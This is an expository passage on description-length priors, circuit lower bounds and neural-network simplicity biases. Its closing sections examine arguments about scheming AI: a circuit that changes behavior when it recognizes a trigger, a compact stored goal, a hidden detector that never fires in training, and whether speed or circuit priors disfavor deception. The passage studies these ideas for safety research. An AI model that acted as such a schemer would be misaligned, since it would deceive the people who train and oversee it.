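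For a function of 100 bits, a lower bound of 3.5n suggests a minimum of about 350 gates. Such a bound can't rule out a circuit of a few hundred gates for Rule A, although unrolling the rule gives one with a billion gates. The example shows how the ranking flips if no such shortcut exists, but it doesn't prove that any particular million-step rule lacks one.

### A superlinear bound for element distinctness

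In November 2026 an OpenAI paper produced the first bound for such an explicit function that grows faster than any constant times n. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, the paper didn't point out this consequence, and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Ryan Williams of MIT noticed it. The paper's main result is a proof that the number of operations needed to multiply two N-by-N matrices grows essentially as N^(9/4). Aaronson had not expected any proof of an exponent above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

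One step in the proof deals with element distinctness, which means deciding whether all the items in a list are different. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) gives an exact version for circuits. The list has 2^w words of 2w bits each, so the input has n = 2w × 2^w bits. For w = 10, that is 1,024 words of 20 bits, or 20,480 bits. For some fixed positive η and all sufficiently large w, any circuit for the task needs more than (n·w^η − 3n)/4 gates. Since w is close to the logarithm of n, the bound grows like n(log n)^η.

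OpenAI proved its result for tensor networks rather than for circuits. A tensor network consists of small tables of numbers joined by wires. To evaluate it, one multiplies the corresponding table entries for each possible assignment of values to the wires, then adds up the products. A table can represent a logic gate by having a 1 where the output is correct for the two inputs and a 0 elsewhere. Other tables copy a wire that feeds several gates. With the circuit's input fixed, any assignment that breaks a gate's rule contributes 0, so only the values the circuit would compute can contribute to the sum. A circuit of s gates becomes a network with at most n + 3s + 2 tables, so a lower bound for networks gives one for circuits.

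Go Check Yourself proved this translation in the proof checker Lean, which had already checked OpenAI's theorem about networks. The paper also built a circuit that solves the task by comparing every pair of words, using at most 4n² gates. Sorting the words first and then comparing neighbors takes only about n log n gates, so the smallest circuit has somewhere between n(log n)^η and n log n gates.

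The bound has little practical force so far. The proof shows that η is positive but doesn't give its value. If η were 0.1, the formula would be positive only when w exceeded 3^10, or 59,049, which means a list of more than 2^59,049 words. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (2026), which also derives the circuit bound, notes that the bound doesn't establish a superlinear running time for Turing machines. This is because unrolling a machine that runs in time proportional to n gives a circuit of about n log n gates, which already satisfies the bound if η is at most 1.

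Element distinctness also needs little circuit depth. A circuit can compare all the pairs at once, so the problem is in AC0. The theorem shows that even a problem with a shallow solution can need more than a fixed number of gates per input bit. It is far too weak to show that a million-step computation needs a billion gates.

### How much data the choice of code can cost

Description length also affects how much data a learner needs. Suppose a learner always chooses the shortest description that fits its examples, and the true rule has a k-bit description. Yang and colleagues give a standard bound: with m random examples, the error rate is at most (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m, with probability at least 1 − δ. For an error rate of 1% with 95% confidence, Rule A's 20,000-bit program needs at most about 1.4 million examples. For the 60-billion-bit gate list, the same formula gives about four trillion.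 The guarantee applies only to inputs like those in training, so two rules can both satisfy it and still disagree on other inputs.

The bound gives only a sufficient number of examples. Pinon and colleagues studied how large the difference between the two learners can be. They assume both can find the shortest consistent description, however long the search takes. The result also holds if simple finite-precision neural networks replace the circuits, because the description lengths differ only by a constant factor.

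If running time is unlimited, a learner that uses Turing machines can need fewer examples than one that uses circuits, by a factor that grows at least as fast as 2ⁿ/n, where n is the number of input bits. The proof uses an artificial function. A short program searches all functions of n bits until it finds one that no small circuit can approximate, then evaluates that function. The program's length barely depends on n, but running it is impractical for all but tiny inputs.

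If the programs must finish in polynomial time, the advantage is much smaller, though it still grows almost in proportion to n. The proof uses parity, which one short program computes for every n, so the program learner needs only a fixed number of examples. With somewhat fewer than n examples, the circuit learner can find a circuit that fits them all but has too few gates to read all n bits. It chooses this circuit because it is small. Any circuit that ignores even one bit computes parity correctly exactly half the time.

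A program can contain a circuit's gate list and a short interpreter for it, so no function's shortest program is much longer than its shortest gate list. Going by the bound on the number of examples, favoring short gate lists therefore has at most a constant-factor advantage over favoring short programs.

No one knows whether the advantage under a polynomial time limit can grow much faster than n. Pinon and colleagues prove that if it can't, then P ≠ NP. Using their bound to show that it can would prove that some problem in P needs circuits larger than n^(1+τ), for some fixed τ above zero. The new bound for element distinctness is too weak for this, because n^(1+τ) eventually exceeds n(log n)^η for any such τ and any η.

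These results don't transfer directly to transformers, because Pinon and colleagues exclude networks that reuse their weights and leave them for later work. A transformer shares weights, which allows short descriptions of some repeated computations, so its disadvantage could be much smaller.

### Doubts about the universal prior as an ideal

Programs never need much more data than circuits in this comparison, which may suggest that the universal prior is the ideal and a circuit prior is a poor substitute. Solomonoff called his prior a kind of "gold standard" for inductive systems, but Sterkenburg doubts that it can serve as one for machine learning.

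One of Sterkenburg's objections concerns Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple hypotheses. He notes that one can replace the fair coin flips in Solomonoff's definition with many other random sources, such as a biased coin, and still get the same set of universal predictors. With a biased coin, a program's weight no longer depends only on its length. These predictors are guaranteed to succeed eventually because they give some positive weight to every hypothesis in a very broad class, and preferring short programs adds nothing to that guarantee.

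He also objects to approximating the ideal, because any predictor that a computer can run loses the guarantee, and the theory gives no reason to prefer one approximation to another. He thinks the advice to approximate Solomonoff induction amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible. He recommends instead studying the assumptions that a given learning method makes.

According to a result in Sterkenburg's chapter, a prior's weights limit how much worse a predictor can do than any of its hypotheses. Suppose the predictor averages its hypotheses by weight, and its penalty for each prediction is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Its total penalty exceeds any hypothesis's total by at most minus the base-2 logarithm of that hypothesis's weight. If Rule A generates the data, this excess is at most about 20,000 bits under the universal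 prior. Under a circuit prior, the limit is about 60 billion bits if Rule A has no smaller circuit. Both predictors eventually learn the rule, but the one with the circuit prior may make far more mistakes first.

A circuit prior has the theoretical advantage that a computer could in principle calculate all its weights for a fixed number of inputs and a size limit, because every circuit finishes. But it depends more strongly than the universal prior on an arbitrary choice, in this case the set of allowed gates. Changing the universal machine changes the length of every program by at most a fixed number of bits, whereas changing the allowed gates can multiply the size of a circuit. Computing the parity of a million bits takes about four million AND, OR and NOT gates, which take about 175 million bits to describe. If exclusive-or counts as a single gate, it takes about a million gates and 40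 million bits.

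## Whether a fixed-size network has a length-based prior at all

Every setting of GPT-2's weights gives a circuit with the same layout, number of gates and running time. In a written exchange in 2024, Nora Belrose used this kind of fact to reject universal, speed and circuit priors. Belrose argued that none of these priors applies because training searches over the parameters of one fixed circuit, not over Turing machines or circuits of different lengths. Evan Hubinger replied that it is "trivially easy" to restrict the formalism to algorithms of a fixed size. Belrose did not see how, and asked for an example.

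Belrose is right about the circuits, but a prior can still favor some functions over others when all the circuits are the same size, because more weight settings may compute one function than another. With randomly chosen weights, a function that a billion settings compute is a billion times as likely as one that only a single setting computes. The dispute therefore depends on whether the functions that many settings compute also have short descriptions.

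### Short programs in strings of equal length

Hubinger's reply rests on a counting argument. Suppose a machine is given a string of N bits, with all 2^N strings equally likely, and reads from the left until it has a complete program. If that program is ℓ bits long, the remaining N − ℓ bits can be anything, so at least 2^(N−ℓ) strings compute the same function. These make up at least 2^(−ℓ) of all the strings, which is the weight the universal prior gives an ℓ-bit program.

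With N = 40, a program that needs 10 bits appears with 2^30 endings, or about a billion, while one that needs 25 bits appears with 2^15. The shorter program is 2^15, or 32,768, times as likely, although every string has the same length. Hubinger also used this idea in discussing Belrose and Pope's essay, arguing that anyone can pad the simplest program for a straight line with comments, so a great many programs produce the line.

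Fixed length allows a length bias but doesn't guarantee one. The bias disappears if the machine uses every bit, for example by treating the 40 bits as the answers to 40 yes-or-no questions. Each function then has exactly one string, and a learner that has seen 39 answers still gives even odds on the last. More generally, *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) states that if all functions with k possible outputs start out equally likely, the probability of each output on an unseen input stays at 1/k, however much data the learner has.

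Ebtekar and colleagues also point out that any prior is a simplicity bias in some code, because one can give an outcome with probability p a codeword of about log₂(1/p) bits. In this sense, every network has a length-based prior, but only in a code built to match that prior. The dispute is about whether the prior also matches a code chosen independently of it, such as program length or the number of gates.

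If a network's weights have finitely many bits, any function computed by a large share of the weight settings has a short program. This is one half of the connection to program length, and it is easy to prove. Suppose that 1 in 2^1,000 of the settings compute a certain function. A program could run every setting on every input, count the settings that compute each function, and assign shorter codewords to functions with more settings. This function's codeword would have about 1,000 bits, so the function has a program of about 1,000 bits plus the code for the architecture. The program would be very slow, but running time doesn't count toward its length.

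A fixed-size network cannot compute every function that has a short program. A short program like the one in Pinon and colleagues' proof can search for the first function of 16,384 bits that no circuit of GPT-2's size, and so no setting of GPT-2's weights, can compute, and then evaluate it. A single pass can therefore favor only some of the functions that the universal prior favors. It is harder to say whether program length predicts the shares of the functions that the network can compute.

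### From spare bits to spare weights

In *From SLT to AIT*, Bushnaq (2025) tries to extend the argument about spare bits to neural networks. The derivation starts with a learner that predicts yes-or-no labels by averaging over all programs of exactly T bits. Each program starts with weight 2^(−T), and the learner shifts weight toward programs that predict well. The programs run on a bounded universal machine, which halts after t steps or when it runs out of its s cells of working memory.

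The learner's error on each label is the logarithmic penalty from the previous section. For any program μ\* that runs within the limits, Bushnaq proves that, in expectation,

total error of the learner ≤ C(μ\*) + total error of μ\*,

where C(μ\*) is the length of the shortest version of μ\* on the bounded machine. The proof needs only the counting argument above. At least 2^(−C(μ\*)) of the strings act like μ\*, so the average gives the whole sequence of labels at least 2^(−C(μ\*)) times the probability that μ\* gives it. Taking logarithms turns this factor into C(μ\*) extra bits of error.

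The time limit t is a cutoff, so a slow program that finishes in time loses no weight. Rule A from the previous section, which has a 20,000-bit program that runs for about a billion steps, keeps its full weight of 2^(−20,000) if t is large enough. Otherwise, the machine stops before the program produces an answer. Speed priors and circuit priors don't work this way. Moving to a different universal machine adds a fixed number of bits, as it does for the universal prior, provided the new machine has enough memory and about t log t steps.

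Bushnaq then replaces the programs with a network. The learner averages over all settings of D real-valued parameters, each equally likely to be anywhere in an interval of length L. For any setting w\*, any tolerance ε and any number of labels m,

total error of the learner ≤ C(w\*, ε) + mε + total error of w\*.

Here C(w\*, ε) measures how rare the function is in parameter space:

C(w\*, ε) = −log₂(volume of the settings that match w\* / L^D).

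A setting matches w\* to within ε if, for every input and label, the base-2 logarithms of the probabilities that the two settings give the label differ by at most ε. If 1 part in 2^1,000 of the volume matches w\* to within 0.001, then over a million labels the learner's total error exceeds that of w\* by at most 1,000 + 1,000 bits, or 0.002 bits per label.

Bushnaq derives this bound mainly because it does not require later inputs to resemble the training data. However, it limits the total error, not when the errors occur. If two functions agree on every training input, the data cannot distinguish them, and the learner may make most of its errors after the inputs change.

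The network bound also holds for any family of functions with adjustable parameters, including polynomials. C(w\*, ε) is a description length in the family's own code, so the bound alone implies nothing about programs or circuits.

### Two conjectures and an obstacle

Bushnaq states the missing connection as two conjectures. According to Conjecture 1, a learner that averages over programs predicts about as well as any setting of the network, apart from the cost of describing the architecture to the machine. Conjecture 2 reverses the roles. It bounds the error of a learner that averages over network weights:

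total error of the learner ≤ C(μ\*) + C(machine, ε) + mε + total error of μ\*.

C(machine, ε) is the number of bits it takes to build the bounded machine into the network's weights. If both conjectures held, replacing programs with networks would be much like changing programming languages.

Bushnaq expects something like Conjecture 1 to be true, because a universal machine with enough time and memory can simulate a network. Conjecture 2 is probably false for many architectures, because they can't simulate a universal machine, even one with limited time and memory. *Deep learning is cheap Solomonoff induction* explicitly states the same condition, that the fitted function must be able to roughly approximate a universal machine with limited computing power.

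Recurrent networks and transformers that generate text can do this. Bushnaq at first thought this ability would be enough to prove Conjecture 2, but could not complete the proof for transformers with chain of thought, because spare weights cannot vary as freely as spare bits.

In the comments on *From SLT to AIT*, Bushnaq describes a network that stores a program with one neuron per bit. A short program leaves some neurons unused. Each neuron outputs its weighted input plus a constant, the bias, or 0 if that sum is negative. A very negative bias keeps an unused neuron's output at 0, so its other weights can vary a good deal without affecting the result. But the bias has to stay negative, and the incoming weights must not become large enough to overcome it. The unread bits in a 40-bit string, by contrast, can take any value.

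Suppose a neuron has two inputs between 0 and 1, and its two incoming weights and its bias are each equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. The probability that the neuron stays silent on every input is 13/48, or about 27%. Silencing it therefore takes about 1.9 bits, whereas leaving a bit unread takes none.

Suppose that a network has S such neurons and a program uses k of them. If fixing the weights takes c bits for each used neuron and 1.9 bits for each unused one, the total is ck + 1.9(S − k), or 1.9S + (c − 1.9)k. The term 1.9S is the same for every program, so it doesn't affect their ranking, but each additional program bit adds c − 1.9 bits instead of one. If c is 10, a 10-bit program is favored over a 25-bit program by a factor of about 2^122 instead of 2^15. This counts only settings that store programs this way, so the network's actual bias toward shorter programs could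 be weaker.

The result would still be a length bias, but with the wrong exponent, and the guarantee would allow several times as many bits of error. Bushnaq reports that attempts at a proof keep producing such factors. In *Proof idea SLT to AIT*, an earlier sketch that Bushnaq later said had many mistakes, the factor grew with the width of the network and the number of bits per parameter.

### Murfet's objection

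The mathematician Daniel Murfet raised a different objection to the earlier sketch, which had described the learning coefficient as "sort of" the length of the shortest program. The learning coefficient, λ, comes from singular learning theory, which studies models in which many parameter settings give the same function. The volume of settings whose average loss is within ε of the best falls roughly like ε^λ as ε shrinks, so a small λ means that a large volume of settings works almost as well as the best. If the loss rises with the square of the error in each of D parameters, λ is D/2. Parameters that can vary without changing the loss add nothing to λ.

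Unused program bits leave some parameters free, which lowers the learning coefficient λ. Murfet pointed out that this proves only an upper bound on λ, which can be lower than the number of bits the program uses, for example if the program corrects errors. A network might store several copies of each bit and take a majority vote, which would use more bits but prevent a small change to one copy from affecting the output. Bushnaq agreed that the original wording was misleading and added that a transformer may have less complicated ways to predict well than simulating a machine that runs a program.

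The volume of settings thus measures how much change a solution tolerates, which is related to its length but distinct from it. If the objection is right, a network could favor a function with a long but robust implementation over one with a short but fragile implementation.

A comment on *Proof idea SLT to AIT* argues that in the standard theory, the learning coefficient must eventually dominate program length as the amount of data grows. The learning coefficient multiplies the logarithm of the number of examples, while program length enters only through a constant term. However, the base-2 logarithm of a million is only about 20, so a constant of thousands of bits could still matter for real data sets. Bushnaq replied that the sketch's bound multiplies program length by the number of bits per weight, so this term grows with the precision. With unlimited precision, Bushnaq expected program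 length to appear where the learning coefficient usually does, but had not yet derived such a bound.

Bushnaq's C(w\*, ε) also requires a match on every possible input, whereas the learning coefficient concerns average loss over the training distribution. The later version of *From SLT to AIT* therefore says that the corresponding coefficient should be at least as large as the ordinary one, but does not determine the difference.

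### The smallest weights that compute a function

A length bias might also appear in how large the weights must be to compute a given function. Weight size matters because engineers commonly train networks with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Proofs about the smallest weights that can compute a function don't depend on how many other weight settings compute it.

#### Circuit size in residual networks

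In *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, Jacot (2025) connects weights with circuits for residual networks, in which each layer adds its result to the existing vector, as in a transformer. Jacot measures a network's complexity, R, roughly by multiplying the size of each weight by the sensitivity of the output to that weight and summing the products. The rigorous definition is more complicated but is also a weighted sum of this kind.

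One can remove many connections from a network with a small R, because about R²/ε² of them are enough to keep the output within ε of the original. With R = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is a million connections, even if the full network has billions, and a circuit of roughly a million gates can then compute approximately the same output. This undermines the inference from a fixed architecture to a fixed complexity, because the number of gates needed can vary with the weights.

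In the other direction, Jacot builds a residual network from the circuits that approximate a function. Turning a circuit into a network and back can square the number of gates, so minimizing R might select a million-gate circuit when a thousand gates would be enough. The functions also have to be fairly smooth. A step function is easy to compute with a circuit, but its jump violates the smoothness condition.

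The squared gap is too wide to settle the example from the previous section. If we ignore constants and smoothness, the minimum R for a function whose smallest circuit has s gates is between about √s and s. If Rule A needs a billion gates, its minimum R is between about 32,000 and a billion. For Rule B's table, with 111,000 gates, it is between about 330 and 111,000. These ranges overlap, so the theorem doesn't establish that small weights favor the table.

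Jacot's construction also measures circuits in a way that favors a few wide layers over many narrow ones, which the plain gate list does not do. Jacot thinks this preference is probably an artifact of the proof.

#### Program length in looped transformers

Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, reaches a different measure by studying a transformer that applies one block of layers repeatedly, with no limit on the number of repetitions. The context grows by one position at each step. Every weight is a multiple of a fixed number δ, up to a maximum size.

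Musat measures weight size by summing the p-th powers of the weights' absolute values, for some p of at least 1, and dividing by δ^p, where δ is the smallest size a nonzero weight can have. Each nonzero weight therefore adds at least 1 to the total. For a function whose shortest program has K bits, the smallest possible total approaches K/log₂K as K grows. A million-bit program would need about 50,000 nonzero weights of size δ.

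A weight's value holds only a few bits, but its location also carries information, so each weight can account for about log₂K bits. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix has about 2^11,400 possible arrangements of 1,000 nonzero entries, so each entry's location contributes about 11 bits. Musat stores a program in such an arrangement, and the rest of the network runs it. Conversely, a program can describe any of these networks by listing the nonzero weights and their locations. The two constructions agree to leading order, which gives a much tighter result than Jacot's.

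This measure doesn't depend on running time. By the formula, Rule A's 20,000-bit program needs about 1,400 nonzero weights, and Rule B's million-bit table needs about 50,000. So small weights favor Rule A in a looped network, however long it runs.

Musat also proves that training with weight decay would compress data about as well as the universal prior's best hypothesis if it found the global optimum and the strength of the decay suited the task's complexity. But the result doesn't extend to randomly chosen weights. Suppose one draws all the weights independently from the same distribution and lets the network grow. If the expected number of nonzero weights grows without limit, networks with small weights become vanishingly rare. If it approaches a finite number, almost no network ever produces output. It remains open whether the networks in the first case could still give a sensible prior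 over programs.

A prior that falls exponentially with Musat's measure doesn't work either. The measure divides program length by the logarithm of that length, so the number of functions grows faster than exponentially as the measure increases, and the weights add up to infinity.

### Whether the architecture decides which prior applies

The architecture matters because a looped network stores a repeated step only once, while an ordinary network needs a copy of the weights for every layer, and weight decay penalizes every copy. *Deep learning is cheap Solomonoff induction* suggests in a footnote that a circuit prior may suit networks better than a program prior, because a function with a small program may not have a small circuit.

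How description length is measured matters too. In *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, Chatterjee and Sudijono (2026) translate short programs with loops into feedforward networks, which have no loops. They describe the weights in a code that can replace a repeated string of bits with one copy and a count, so a thousand identical layers take only slightly more bits than one.

One of their programs tests whether a number up to N is prime by looping over all pairs of smaller numbers and multiplying them. The network has to unroll these loops, but its description grows only with the logarithm of N. They prove that, among the networks that fit n random examples, the one with the shortest description has an error rate of at most a constant times (ln N)/n. Always answering "not prime" already gives an error rate of about 1/ln N, so the guarantee is useful only when n is well above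 (ln N)².

Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, design such codes for transformers. In their basic construction, a row of learned prompt tokens stores a program of |z| bits, and the other weights act as an interpreter. The number of layers grows with the time limit, and the number of prompt tokens grows with the memory limit. They then choose a prior that gives these weights a description length of |z| bits. The preference for short programs comes from this choice, and they stress that one could put any other prior on the same architecture.

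Their comparison of codes shows how easily the connection to program length breaks:

- Sharing weights between layers, storing them coarsely and adjusting the number of prompt tokens gives a description of about |z| bits, plus the logarithm of the memory limit.
- A code that gives every weight the same number of bits grows with the size of the network, even if the function is trivial.
- Storing the program in the feed-forward parts instead of the prompt makes the bound grow with |z|². A 1,000-bit program would then take on the order of a million bits.

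Shaw and colleagues also note that a finite transformer can't be strictly universal, so they prove their guarantees for families of transformers with growing limits on time and memory.

| Work | Network | What it measures | Related complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bushnaq | Any family with adjustable parameters | Volume of settings that give nearly the same function | Program length within time and memory limits, if Conjecture 2 holds |
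| Jacot | Residual networks of any size | Smallest sum of weights, adjusted for sensitivity | Circuit size, up to squaring |
| Musat | Looped transformers with unlimited steps | Smallest weight norm | Program length divided by its logarithm |
| Chatterjee and Sudijono | Feedforward networks | Shortest compressed list of weights | Length of a simple program with loops |
| Shaw and colleagues | Transformers with a chosen prior | Shortest description of the weights and the data | Program length as the limits grow |

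For language models, the answer may also depend on the stage of training. In pretraining, a model predicts each next token of existing text in a single pass. Its layers have separate weights, so a long calculation has to fit into a fixed number of layers, and a circuit measure seems more natural. When developers later reward a model for the final answer to a long chain of thought, the reward depends on many passes through the same weights. Musat expects the result for looped transformers to hold for most Turing-complete looped architectures, and discusses how to adapt the construction to models that turn their internal state into tokens after every pass. However, the theorem assumes unlimited context, which a model with a fixed window doesn't have.

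Ebtekar and colleagues argue that frontier AI systems roughly approximate Solomonoff induction, though they call the evidence preliminary. They measure program length relative to all the information already available, so a familiar method counts as short even if its code is long. This removes the need for an absolute standard of simplicity, but it makes the prior depend on what the learner starts with. The claim therefore doesn't rank functions for a particular network until someone specifies that starting information.

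### What the theorems leave out about gradient descent

None of these theorems describes gradient descent, which starts at one setting of the weights and moves in small steps. Bushnaq's learner averages over every setting. Gradient descent may more easily reach a function that a large volume of settings compute, but the bound doesn't prove this. Chatterjee and Sudijono's review of earlier work notes experiments in which certain randomly initialized networks tend to compute low-complexity functions.

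Ordinary weight decay does not penalize Jacot's R. Jacot proves that the functions with a given rate of growth in circuit size form a nearly convex set, provided that halving the error multiplies the circuit size by more than four. Mixing two such functions then gives another function of similar complexity. Convex problems have no bad local minima, so this result raises the hope that training could avoid getting stuck. But R is not convex as a function of the weights, and a proof that gradient descent finds a nearly minimal circuit remains a goal for future work. Musat's theorem and that of Chatterjee and Sudijono likewise apply only if the learner finds the minimum.

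Shaw and colleagues tested whether it does. They trained transformers on parity, using a differentiable version of their description length as the objective, and compared the results with weights that they had constructed by hand:

| Starting weights | Objective | Description of the weights | Training accuracy | Accuracy beyond the training distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary prediction loss | Not measured | 100% | 56.4% |
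| Random | Description length | 2.8 million bits | 100% | 60.4% |
| Constructed by hand | Description length | 870 bits | 100% | 100% |

The objective strongly favored the hand-built solution, whose description was about 3,200 times shorter, but training from random weights failed to find anything comparable. Shaw and colleagues found a similar failure in a simpler network that only had to copy its input, and they suggest that the learned prior over weights may be one cause. The compact solution needed several narrow clusters of weight values, but the prior collapsed into a single broad cluster during training.

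## What bounded size changes in arguments about learned goals

A bound on a trained network's size is enough to rule out some arguments about learned goals, even though nobody knows the network's exact prior.

### What drops out and what remains

The universal prior ignores running time, and one speculative argument for scheming depends on this. A short program could simulate a universe with very simple physical laws until intelligent beings evolve. Those beings might work out that someone outside is using the program's output, and then make that output correct as part of a plan to escape. Belrose and Pope, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, trace the current literature on scheming to Paul Christiano's speculations about such cases.

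A single forward pass can't run this kind of simulation. Intelligent life took about four billion years, or roughly 10¹⁷ seconds, to evolve on Earth. Even if one gate could advance the simulation by a second, the circuit would have to be 10¹⁷ gates deep, and the rough estimate for GPT-2's depth was 340,000 gates. But the main case for scheming doesn't need such simulations. In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether training would produce schemers, Carlsmith (2023) doubts that these unbounded arguments deserve much weight, if any, and relies on others.

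The assumption that computation carries no penalty matters more. The universal prior does not reduce a model's weight for running a million steps of reasoning about its own goal before it starts its task. In a network with a fixed number of layers, the reasoning and the task must both fit within those layers.

Several features usually attributed to a schemer need little computation, so a bounded circuit can still have them. One is changing behavior in a recognized situation. A circuit can compare 100 input bits with a fixed pattern using at most 199 gates, and another 49 gates can switch a 16-bit output from one token to another. Recognizing a real opportunity to escape is much harder than matching a pattern, but the switch itself needs few gates. A stored goal can also be small. If a model already has 2^50 concepts, 50 bits can specify any one of them as its goal. A circuit can also contain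 a compact planner if it needs only a few rounds of planning, because each round needs its own layers.

Even if these parts survive, training may not favor them. Belrose and Pope argue that a planner with a replaceable goal is inefficient, because it has to keep information that matters only for other goals and can't specialize in the one it has. They also expect the chains of if-then reasoning involved in scheming to be hard to implement in shallow networks. Carlsmith agrees that rules of thumb often beat explicit planning in a narrow range of situations, but thinks that a wide range of tasks favors a general ability to plan.

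### Search inside a fixed number of layers

Exhaustive search soon requires more computation than a single pass can perform. Suppose every chess position has 30 legal moves. Looking seven moves ahead, counting each player's turn as one move, then means considering 30^7, or about 22 billion, sequences. The network in the chess program Leela Chess Zero has 109 million parameters and processes 64 squares, so one pass takes at most about 7 billion multiply-adds, which is less than one per sequence.

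A network can still look ahead along a few promising lines. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela's 15-layer network without its usual external search program. They selected 22,500 puzzles, from a set of 900,000, that the network solved and a weaker version did not. They ran the network on each puzzle and on a slightly altered position, then copied the internal values for one square from the altered run into the original run.

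The important square was often one the player would reach only after the opponent's reply. Disturbing the network's internal values for that square in layer 10 had the same average effect as lowering the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. The largest effect among 61 other squares was, on average, like a drop from 50% to 37%. A simple classifier could also identify this future square from the network's internal values with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights. Jenner and colleagues tested only one line of play per puzzle, so they didn't establish that the network compares alternatives.

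Planning can reach much further when a network carries its internal state from one move to the next. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) examined a network with 1.29 million parameters that plays a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, in which a wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The network applies three layers three times per move. A simple classifier could predict the direction of box movements up to 50 steps ahead from the network's internal state, with over 90% accuracy. When the researchers edited that state to change a box's predicted direction, the network's action changed accordingly in 49% of cases.

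Six extra rounds of computation at the start of a level raised the network's success rate by 4.7%. The network had also learned to walk in circles before making irreversible moves to get more time to compute. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that it generated several plans and chose the one with the highest predicted value, but they have low confidence in this finding.

Later work found more look-ahead in Leela. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines, but that how much it does so depends strongly on the position.

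*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reads out the move the network would choose after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer had the correct move but the final layer replaced it, often with a safer one. Look-ahead was working normally in these puzzles. In 97% of them, the network's estimate of its winning chances was higher for the correct move than for the move it chose. Reducing the weight that a late layer gave to the opponent's threats restored the correct move in 71.7% of the puzzles.

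This result supports Belrose and Pope's point that an objective inside a network may be a poor guide to what the network does. Leela contains a way of looking ahead and an estimate of who is winning, but a learned preference for safe moves can override both.

### How many steps language models plan without writing

Chess is a special case, because Leela trained on enormous numbers of games. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, tested language models on a simpler task with a number of steps they could set exactly. Several branches of equal length lead out from a central node. Given the last node of one branch, the model must name its first node, which requires tracing the whole branch. Each model trained on branches of a single length and received feedback only on its final answer. A length counted as solved if the model did detectably better than chance.

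| Model | Most steps solved |
|---|---|
| Transformer with 8 layers and 1.6 million parameters, trained from scratch | 3 |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, after further training on the task | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, with examples in the prompt and no further training | 7 |
| Best further-trained models, tested on longer branches than in training | 8 |
| Models trained to write out the steps | 20, the most tested |

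The number of layers doesn't explain these limits. In principle, each node can find the node two steps closer to the center by looking up its neighbor's neighbor. Each further round of lookups doubles the distance, so three rounds cover eight steps. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which small transformers handled at least 15 steps after training on a mixture of short and long problems. The bottleneck is therefore finding such a method during training, which doesn't reward one that is nearly complete. Adding layers to the small transformer didn't help.

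Larger models do better at simpler forms of planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tested five Qwen-3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must select "accountant" before it can choose correctly between "a" and "an". Only models with at least 14 billion parameters succeeded consistently.

### Whether a penalty on computation disfavors deception

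A model that values its assigned task only has to work out how to do it. A schemer also has to work out that doing the task well serves its own goal. In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger suggests that some penalty on computation might rule out deception because of this extra work, then gives three reasons for doubt.

A penalty on computation doesn't work by itself, because a strong enough penalty on depth or running time selects a lookup table. A table of 10,000 inputs with 100 bits each needs a circuit only about 22 gates deep, which is shallower than any rule that takes more steps in sequence. (A commenter points out that a very simple rule, such as copying one input bit, is shallower than a table.) Even without a full table, a learner that saves computation may generalize badly. If balls in a box collide only with their neighbors during training, checking only neighboring pairs takes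 less computation, but that method fails once the balls mix.

The prior therefore has to penalize long descriptions as well, and it could disfavor an honest model if that model's goal takes much longer to describe. Penalizing circuit size avoids having to choose a balance between the two penalties, because the number of gates is already a kind of description length. But Hubinger saw no clear reason why the resulting balance would favor honest models.

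Memory also weakens the argument. A model could work out once that it should pursue the training objective, store that conclusion, and look it up later. The penalty then applies only to the lookup. Carlsmith adds that a stored conclusion takes up space much as a stored goal does, and that training might keep the conclusion but discard the goal that led to it, leaving a model that simply tries to do well in training.

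Hubinger's remaining objection concerns models that search for a method of solving each problem. The fastest way to search is to take a method that is easy to find, probably a simple one, rather than look for the fastest method. A prior that favors fast models could therefore select a model whose internal search favors simplicity, and so restore the bias toward deception. Hubinger concedes that a simplicity prior has a similar weakness, since the simplest search procedure need not use the same measure of simplicity as the prior.

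*Musings on the Speed Prior* left open whether circuit size might work. In the 2024 exchange with Belrose, Hubinger wrote that circuit priors "don't get rid of deceptive alignment" and that it seemed out of reach to find a prior that does. Hubinger didn't explain the change of mind in that comment, but the objections about memory and internal search both apply to circuits.

A circuit prior rules out one simple kind of schemer. Suppose a circuit behaves well unless a detector fires, and the detector never fires on any training input. Replacing the detector's output with a constant 0 leaves the training behavior unchanged and makes the detector's gates unnecessary. The smallest circuit that fits the data therefore has no such detector. The same deletion also shortens a program, so a prior that favors short programs rules out this schemer too. The argument fails if the deceptive reasoning produces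 the good behavior in training, because deleting it would then change that behavior. Also, a trained network isn't the smallest circuit that fits its data, so it has room for parts that training never uses.

### Carlsmith's estimate of the costs

Carlsmith tried to estimate both sides, starting with how many parameters a schemer's simpler goal would save. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them for concepts as complex as honesty, and has at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes at most about a million parameters on average, or 0.0001% of the model. This overstates the saving, because a schemer also has to understand honesty to imitate it. If the only difference is which concept the goal points to, the saving is at most about 50 parameters in Carlsmith's example with 2^50 concepts.

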